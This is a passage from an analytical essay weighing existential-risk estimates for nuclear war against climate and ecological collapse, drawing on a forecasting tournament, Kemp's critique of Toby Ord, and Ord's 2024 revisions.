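The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every event in the table that both groups judged. In the tournament, they put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at twice the superforecasters' figure, and the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction at more than seven times theirs. Months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, did little to bring the estimates closer, which suggests that the groups didn't disagree simply because each lacked the other's information.

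Both groups' forecasts are open to doubt. People who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of experts probably leans towards alarm. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolved within about a year, and Kemp cites evidence that even the best of them have little accuracy beyond 12 months. The institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. People who did well on those questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The results so far therefore give no good reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

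The forecasts are also too imprecise to support fine comparisons. The superforecasters' 4 per cent by 2100 and 1 per cent by 2045 both work out at about 0.05 per cent a year. But the first figure is for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, while the second, from the 2024 study, is for one that kills 10 million. If both rates were right and steady, nearly every nuclear war that killed 10 million people would have to go on to kill 800 million. That seems unlikely, since a war could stop after a few cities. The forecasts don't necessarily contradict each other, because they came from different panels and the risk might rise later in the century.

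In the experts' forecasts, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent for the deaths of a tenth of humanity and 0.24 per cent for 10 million deaths. Both fall within the range Hellman gave for a full-scale war during the Cold War.

### Kemp's objections to Ord

Kemp calls Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change "largely baseless". He also complains that Ord never defines humanity's "potential". That complaint applies to part of the figure, because it covers permanent collapses as well as extinction, and Ord doesn't say how much of it is extinction.

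Kemp also objects, as he does to MacAskill, that Ord answered the easier question of whether the direct effects of warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ord does discuss indirect effects, such as hunger that leads to war, but separately, as "risk factors" that make other catastrophes more likely. This is a reasonable way to organise a book, but if a drought set off a nuclear war, Ord's table might count the result under nuclear war. His two ecological figures could then be too low as a measure of the total risk from ecological damage.

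Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as completely objective, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by Michael Aird, who generally admires Ord's book, calls even this margin surprisingly narrow. Aird thought uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after years of research. A reader replied that Ord had probably rounded to the nearest power of ten. Anything between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 300 rounds to 1 in 1,000, so the factor of 3 may reflect little more than rounding.

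The best defence of Ord's estimates is that a rough number for a stated event and period is easier to criticise than an adjective. Aird noticed that Ord rated other environmental damage as ten times more dangerous than natural pandemics, and suspected that this was too high. He couldn't have made that objection if Ord had called both "serious threats". Kemp himself complains that scientific papers call warming "existential" or "beyond catastrophic" without defining the words. His own position, that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause extinction, is fairly close to the reasoning behind Ord's 1 in 1,000.

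### Ord's later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the risks from climate change and nuclear war had changed, but gave no new numerical estimates for either. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, for two reasons. The highest emissions scenario, which lies behind many of the direst predictions, no longer looks realistic. The IPCC has also narrowed its estimate of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more than that. It is now 2.5 to 4 °C, with a 95 per cent chance of less than 5 °C. This matters because much of Ord's original concern was that the climate might respond more strongly than expected.

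Kemp is less hopeful about the same developments. He agrees that the worst emissions scenario has become less likely, but cites a study of economic growth that put the chance of exceeding it above 35 per cent. He also gives an 18 per cent chance that a doubling of atmospheric CO2 would cause at least 4.5 °C of warming. That looks too high, because the IPCC's new range leaves roughly a 17 per cent chance of anything above 4 °C, if warming is about as likely to fall below the range as above it.

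Kemp's argument about damage is stronger. In successive reports, the IPCC has raised its estimate of the risk at any given temperature. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* made the same point against Ord, who set out three steps (how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage that does) and found good news about only the first two. The commenter thought that worse damage at each temperature might cancel the benefit of lower expected temperatures, though he also advised some scepticism about the IPCC's chart. Ord's revision is probably right about extreme warming, but less clearly so about the total risk.

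Ord said, "Nuclear risk is up." He pointed to the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of New START, and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction. He didn't think the danger had reached the level of the Cuban missile crisis. He hadn't rated nuclear war higher in 2020 partly because scientists knew of no way that a war with the existing arsenals would lead to extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

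### How far these numbers can settle the comparison

Ord's two ecological figures add up to about 1 in 500, twice his figure for nuclear war. He has since lowered his estimate of climate risk and raised his estimate of nuclear risk, which shifts the comparison towards nuclear war. Neither the original comparison nor the revisions deserve much weight, because a factor of two is smaller than the error he allows for each number.

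Forecasters can't use events to correct estimates of extinction risk, just as decades without nuclear war hardly help them choose between small yearly risks. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100, a century of survival would favour the first by odds of only about 1.01 to 1. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right, which is impossible with forecasts of extinction.

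Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction caused by AI, the typical answer was a few per cent. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of other rare events, the typical answer fell to less than one in a million. Experts' answers may change less than the public's, but there is no way to check.

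Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that humanity has "never encountered a more dangerous period", but his estimates offer little support for fears of ecological collapse. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, with most of it coming from AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together made up about 2 per cent of that risk.

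The tournament's forecasts include a probability that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity, but no equivalent for ecological collapse. Nuclear weapons account for almost half of the superforecasters' 9 per cent for all causes, and AI and pandemics for most of the rest, which seems to leave little for ecological causes. This is weak evidence, because medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for all causes, and participants may have counted a war over food as a nuclear catastrophe. The votes of the 81 biodiversity experts who advised the British government don't fill the gap, because they were about which kinds of ecosystem matter most to Britain.
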